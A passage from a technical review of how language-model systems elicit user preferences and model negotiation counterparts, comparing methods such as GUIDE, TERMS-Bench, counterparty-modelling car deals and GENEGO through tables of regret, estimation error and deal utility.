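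The prompted model had no data about other users, so the large gap between it and CAPE is not a fair measure of better inference. Comparing CAPE's own variants is more informative. With five questions chosen adaptively, CAPE closed 24% of the remaining gap, compared with 21% for questions chosen at random. Adaptive choice therefore saved about one question in six. Without the learned links between preferences, extra questions barely improved on the population average, so most of the benefit of asking came from what an answer implied about other preferences.

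OPEN could not use its statistical model with open-ended questions. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. A language model asks the user free-form questions about the results of an experiment, then uses the replies to label which of two results the user would prefer. One sentence from the user can produce many labels. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions that includes a measure of uncertainty, estimates utilities from these labels and allows for errors in them. The method beat both language models alone and statistical methods that learned from structured feedback, especially when feedback was scarce. However, the tests measured how well the methods found good outcomes, not how accurately they estimated utilities.

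*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct update to OPEN and PEBOL. It simulates five types of investor, each with known weights on the features of 75 investment portfolios. The method first looks for the considerations that matter to the investor, then mixes comparisons with other kinds of question. It can also start from priors based on a survey of real investors. The table shows average regret, the utility lost by recommending the wrong portfolio, over 50 simulations of each type of investor.

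| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey priors or search for considerations | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, with survey priors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, with both | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Survey priors made no difference by themselves. The large improvement came when GUIDE could also search for relevant considerations, and adding more kinds of question then helped very little. This suggests that a better list of features is a third source of improvement, alongside better questions and better inference. OPEN's results fit this explanation, because OPEN relied on yes-or-no features that a language model had invented, while even the simplest version of GUIDE used measured features of the portfolios. GUIDE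 had an advantage, however, because the investors' true preferences were also defined over such measured features. GUIDE also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Full GUIDE's regret more than doubled between the fifth question and the fifteenth. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to competition between types of question, which can disturb an estimate that already fits well. More evidence should not usually make recommendations worse if the model of the answers is accurate, so the likelihood for at least one type of question is probably wrong. GUIDE can stop early when its estimates settle, but the researchers made every system ask all 15 questions.

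GUIDE's advantage was less consistent against GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three. Tiwari and colleagues also compared some estimated weights with the true ones. For the weight one investor placed on diversification, only the versions with both the survey priors and the search for considerations produced estimates that overlapped the true value. The other versions converged on wrong values with high confidence.

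### Estimating what bidders would pay

In auctions, the hidden preferences are amounts of money. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which each bidder wants some combination of six items, such as headphones and tablets. The six items form 64 possible bundles. Some items are substitutes and others work better together, so the value of a bundle is not the sum of its items' separate values. A program called a proxy questions each bidder and bids on their behalf.

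The classical proxy asks the bidder what specific bundles are worth and which bundle they would choose at given prices. It assigns any other bundle the value of the most valuable known bundle inside it. If the only known value is $300 for a tablet, the proxy also values the tablet with a stylus at $300. With enough questions its estimates become exact, but the early ones are far too low.

Huang and colleagues added a language model, GPT-4o mini, in stages and counted how many exchanges with each bidder the auction needed to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

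| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates the other bundles | 4 |
| Language model also asks one open-ended question | 2 |

Letting the language model choose among the classical questions did not help. The first improvement came from its direct estimates of the value of bundles it had not asked about, which the proxy cut by 25% to avoid bidding too much. The second came from an open-ended question that the classical proxy could not have asked. In this case, the language model's direct estimates made up for the structured learner's slow early progress.

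The classical proxy was still better at finding exact values. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the language model for the first ten rounds, then switches to the classical questions and gradually phases out the model's guesses. At 50 exchanges, the hybrid's estimated values had a lower average absolute error than the classical proxy's in all three auction settings, but the classical proxy reached zero error about ten exchanges sooner.

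The 27 bidders were simulated, and GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and their proxies, which may have made the valuations unusually easy to guess. Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned broadly similar values from the same bidder descriptions, so the valuations were not peculiar to one model, but neither model's values came from real bidders. The classical proxy is also a weak baseline for early estimates because it does not predict unknown values. A statistical model that learned how bundle values relate to one another would be a stronger baseline.

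*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to allocating university courses. Its method used one free-text statement from each simulated student and improved allocation efficiency by up to 20%. This figure measures the value of the final allocation, not the accuracy of the estimated course values.

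## Bargaining agents that estimate their counterpart and then act

A bargaining agent estimates the preferences of someone who wants a different deal, so it can't simply act on what it learns, as a program bidding on a user's behalf can. It has to decide what to offer, what to refuse and when to stop, and it can fail at either the estimate or these decisions. Experiments from 2026 examine the two steps separately, by grading agents' estimates or by giving agents the counterpart's actual preferences.

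In price negotiations, most models' estimates of the counterpart's attitude were no better than assigning equal probability to each possibility. Giving one of the strongest models a correct posterior barely helped it, although telling it the counterpart's actual attitude helped a great deal. In negotiations over a car, giving an agent a list of the other side's priorities made deals slightly better overall but did not reliably benefit that agent.

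### Haggling with a simulated counterpart

The price negotiations come from TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. An LLM plays the buyer or the seller and has up to ten rounds to agree on one price within a range of 100 points. It knows its own reservation value but not the counterpart's reservation value, urgency (from 0 to 1) or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A fixed program makes all the counterpart's decisions, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words.

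The program's rule for counteroffers shows why the traits are hard to infer. Each time, the counterpart moves part of the way from its last offer to its reservation value. If it is neutral and the agent has not been conceding, that part is

0.12 + 0.28 × urgency

before random noise. Suppose a seller cuts its price from 70 to 62.2. A reservation value of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 would explain this, because 26% of 30 is 7.8. So would a reservation value of 50.5 and an urgency of 1, because 40% of 19.5 is also 7.8. The seller's next price would be 56.4 with the lower reservation value and 57.5 with the higher one, a difference that noise could easily hide.

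Thirteen LLMs each played the same 1,800 games, with reasoning at its highest setting for models that had such a setting. In a third of the games, no price suited both sides. The agents reported their estimates of the three traits as they negotiated. The table gives the average absolute error for reservation value and urgency, as a fraction of the range, and the Brier score for stance, where equal probabilities score 0.333. The last column compares the value an agent obtained with that obtained by a reference program, which is given the simulator's rules, updates by Bayes' rule and plans ahead.

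| Model | Reservation value | Urgency | Stance (Brier) | Stance correct | Share of reference result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.326 | 45% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.118 | 0.243 | 0.325 | 46% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.352 | 46% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 43% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.125 | 0.246 | 0.339 | 43% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.345 | 43% | 67% |
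| Grok 4.20 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.324 | 45% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.126 | 0.262 | 0.337 | 44% | 59% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.121 | 0.256 | 0.364 | 42% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.345 | 39% | 22% |

Only three of these ten models scored better on stance than assigning equal probabilities would, and their lead of less than 0.01 is within the margin of error. They did name the right stance more often than the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right equally often, but Gemini scored worse because it was more overconfident. Even a model that was right 46% of the time and always reported 46% confidence would score only 0.322.

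Part of the difficulty comes from the test, because some counterparts keep the same tone whatever their stance. Their offers still provide evidence, so estimates should improve as offers accumulate. But Zhang and colleagues found that every frontier model's overall error stayed flat or rose during the negotiation.

The errors on reservation value look better, but they also need a baseline. An agent that ignored its counterpart could assume that the counterpart's limit is a fixed distance from its own. Given how much that distance varied in the games where a deal was possible, the best such rule would have an average error of at least 0.12, and more if the distances in the no-deal games were large. Most of the models have errors close to that lower bound, so they may have learned only a little about the counterpart's limit. GPT-4o mini's error was clearly higher.

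GPT-4o mini also had the lowest error on urgency, although it was the weakest negotiator. Cautious guesses near the middle of the scale may have been more accurate than attempts to infer the counterpart's urgency.

The accuracy of a model's estimates was only weakly related to its result. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error across the three traits but only the tenth-best result, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and the fifth-best result. The rank correlation between low error and a high share of the reference result is about 0.3, which could well be chance with so few models.

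### When informative messages cost money

The simulator can change what a counterpart's messages reveal without changing how the counterpart sets prices. The messages' tone reflects the counterpart's stance in one version and is always neutral in the other. An agent that ignored tone would do about equally well against both versions, while one that used it sensibly would do better against the version whose tone is informative.

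All 13 models did worse when it was informative. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the gap between the two reservation values for GPT-5.4 to 7.2% for GPT-5.5, and was statistically significant for nine models. Claude Opus 4.6, which on average captured more of this gap than any other model, lost 6.3%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. An agent could respond this way even if it read the tone correctly. A friendly tone suggests that the counterpart is willing to compromise, which is a reason to hold out for a better price, but the agent may reciprocate by conceding. The comparison does not show how often agents misread the tone and how often they read it correctly but responded badly.

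When the negotiations concerned real Amazon products with a public reference price, all 11 models tested lost less than before, and Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell to 2.1%. The agents probably paid less attention to tone because they had a reference price to rely on.

### A correct posterior and the exact answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better beliefs would improve the agents' decisions. In one condition, they added a short summary of the correct Bayesian posterior to the prompt each round, giving the expected reservation value, its 90% interval and the probability of each stance. In another, they revealed the three traits exactly. The table shows how much of the gap between each agent and the reference program each condition closed.

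| Model | Closed by the correct posterior | Further closed by the exact traits | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o mini could not use the exact answer even when it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 used it well enough to overtake the reference program, but gained almost nothing from correct probabilities. Similarly, when Cui and Lin replaced the beliefs of BOND's student, the student's actions rarely changed.

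Zhang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty limits Claude Opus 4.7, but the reference program gets its result from the same posterior without ever learning the exact traits. Nearly all of Opus 4.7's gap therefore comes from failing to make the best use of the right probabilities. The program does have the advantage of knowing how each type of counterpart will respond to any offer. Giving Opus 4.7 those response rules along with the posterior would show whether it lacked this knowledge or the ability to plan with it.

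### Knowing what the other side wants from a car deal

Knowing the other side's preferences should help most when negotiators can trade one issue against another, which a negotiation over price alone doesn't allow. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this using a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, trade-in value, model, colour and warranty. Each side's utility is a weighted sum over these terms, with randomly drawn weights. On their scale, 0 is the point at which a party would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

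An informed agent's prompt lists the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible items. The list includes, for example, the buyer's preference for a lower price and a sedan, but no numerical weights. The agent therefore knows roughly what matters most to the other side, but not how much of one item would make up for another. The prompt also includes an instruction to use the critical items as leverage and never concede them without getting something in return.

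Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, for 100 negotiations in each condition. Cosentino and colleagues appear to average only completed deals, so the last two columns recalculate the averages with every failed negotiation counted as 0.

| Who was informed | Buyer | Seller | No deal | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
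| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

An informed buyer gained very little. When only the seller was informed, completed deals were clearly better for the buyer and somewhat worse for the seller. Including failed negotiations removes the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss, although the rise in failures could be due to chance.

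To check whether the agents had understood the information, Cosentino and colleagues had another LLM read their reasoning at each turn and list what they believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation, but this is weak evidence that they can infer preferences, because the answers were in the prompt. Uninformed agents had only the conversation to work from, and they also did better than chance.

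The agents used these beliefs badly. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but those offers rarely improved the terms that mattered most to the sellers. A seller that offers faster delivery because the buyer wants it, for instance, should ask for a higher price or a smaller trade-in allowance in return. When the two sides wanted different options on features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, within $1,000 on average.

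The final price also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. An agent that settles near the opening price can gain little from knowing the weights more accurately.

The prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. Both sides' prompts include the line "Making a deal is important!" and, from the sixteenth turn, an instruction to converge on a deal. A seller with a list of the buyer's wishes can easily follow that instruction by accommodating them. Running the same test without the pressure to agree would show how much of the accommodation came from the prompts.

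The information did make deals more efficient when both sides had it, raising the sum of their utilities in completed deals from 1.096 to 1.148. This may help explain why agents in the sports facility game reached full agreement more often with structured estimates than with direct ones. An agent that accommodates the others is useful when the aim is a deal everyone can accept, even if it gets little for itself.

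Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name a concession, a demand and a package combining them before every offer. Among informed agents, the efficiency of deals stayed about the same, while failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but together they reopened the trade-in allowance.

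The main results held with DeepSeek-R1. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Informing only the buyer lowered the buyer's utility by 0.013, which is well within the noise.

### Why several valuations can lead to the same deal

An earlier experiment used a fixed rule to turn the estimate into an offer. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models a step-by-step procedure for Deal-or-No-Deal, the game of dividing books, hats and balls. Each player's values for all the items add up to 10. The agent starts by treating every valuation the counterpart could have as equally likely. It then proposes the division that is best for itself among those that might be envy-free, meaning that neither side prefers the other's share. If the counterpart refuses, the agent rules out the valuations under which the counterpart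 should have accepted.

Suppose an agent and its counterpart are dividing one book, one hat and three balls, which are worth 10 points in total to the counterpart. If each item is worth a whole number of points, there are 26 possible valuations. The agent offers the book and the hat and keeps the balls. A counterpart that places no value on balls would get all 10 points from this offer, so it would accept. A refusal therefore rules out the 11 valuations in which balls are worth 0 and leaves 15.

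The agent may not need to narrow the list to one. Suppose it values the book at 1, the hat at 0 and each ball at 3, and two valuations of the counterpart remain:

| Counterpart's values | Book | Hat | Each ball | Worth of the hat and one ball | Worth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possibility | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The other | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Under both valuations, giving the counterpart the hat and one ball is envy-free, and no other envy-free division has a higher combined value. If the book is worth 1 to the counterpart, also giving it the book is equally good. The agent can propose this division without knowing which valuation is right. Hua and colleagues call such valuations indistinguishable.

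Counterparts with values of 1, 3 and 2 and of 0, 4 and 2 are indistinguishable only for this decision. If the players later discussed swapping the hat for two balls, the first counterpart would gain a point, while the second would be indifferent. The argument also depends on defining the best division by combined value and fairness. An agent trying to get as much as possible for itself would need to know the least its counterpart would accept.

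Hua and colleagues tested the procedure on 44 difficult cases, in which the players had similar values and an envy-free division existed. When both players used it, the final list contained the true valuation 95% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 80% for Claude 3 Opus. The final list was about 70% shorter than the initial one and always contained at least one valuation that led to a best division, even when the true one was missing.

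Claude 3 Opus had the least accurate lists but the best results. Its two players earned a combined 12.31 of a possible 12.48 points with the procedure, up from 5.70 without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total rose from 11.11 to 12.11. Hua and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to accurate estimates, but the procedure also specifies which divisions the agents should propose and requires those divisions to be fair. Testing a version that keeps the proposal rules but removes the updating would show how much the estimates contributed.

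As in the car negotiations, the other side could get much of the benefit. When only the first player used the procedure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in that role fell from 5.55 to 4.88, while its opponent's rose from 5.57 to 6.57. But Claude 3 Opus, which negotiated badly without the procedure, improved from 2.68 to 5.09 when it was the only player using it.

### Turning pairwise judgements into an order

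*GENEGO* also surrounds a language model with explicit rules, but estimates only the order of the counterpart's priorities. Its partner model asks the language model which of two items the counterpart seems to want more, and combines the answers with a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each item a positive strength:

P(item i beats item j) = strength of i ÷ (strength of i + strength of j)

The Bradley-Terry model is Luce's rule applied to two items at a time. Suppose a language model reads a campsite dialogue and judges each pair of items 15 times. It picks food over water 10 times, food over firewood 12 times and water over firewood 10 times. Strengths of 4 for food, 2 for water and 1 for firewood fit these counts exactly, because they predict rates of 4/(4+2), 4/(4+1) and 2/(2+1). The estimated order is food, water, firewood.

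The method can also combine answers that contradict each other. If the language model picked food over water, water over firewood and firewood over food equally often, the three strengths would be equal and the estimator could not rank the items. Asking the model for the whole order at once would hide that conflict.

The fitted strengths reflect how consistently the language model picks one item over another, so they are not estimates of the counterpart's scores. If a dialogue makes the order obvious, the model might pick food every time, and the fitted strength of food would grow without limit even if the true scores were 5, 4 and 3.

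GENEGO's partner model found the exact order of the partner's preferences on 82% of turns and the top item on 97%. Its confidence score comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and checks how much the result changes. The order was right 14% of the time when confidence was low and 94% when it was high. An agent could use this score to decide whether to act on the estimate or keep asking.

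The complete GENEGO agent averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, compared with 19.1 for a strong agent that used only a prompt. This gain cannot be credited to the estimator, because GENEGO also keeps a record of every offer it has made or agreed to and uses a tit-for-tat rule that stops it from going below its walk-away point. Prompted agents tend to forget earlier offers and to give up value to keep the conversation going, so either part could have raised the score without any knowledge of the counterpart. A fair test of the estimator would compare GENEGO with a version that lacks only the partner model.

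*PieArena* (2026) covers a broader set of negotiations but has the same difficulty. Its enhanced agents get help inferring preferences, and a separate module plans their goals and tactics for each round. Together, these additions helped weaker models a great deal and frontier models only modestly.
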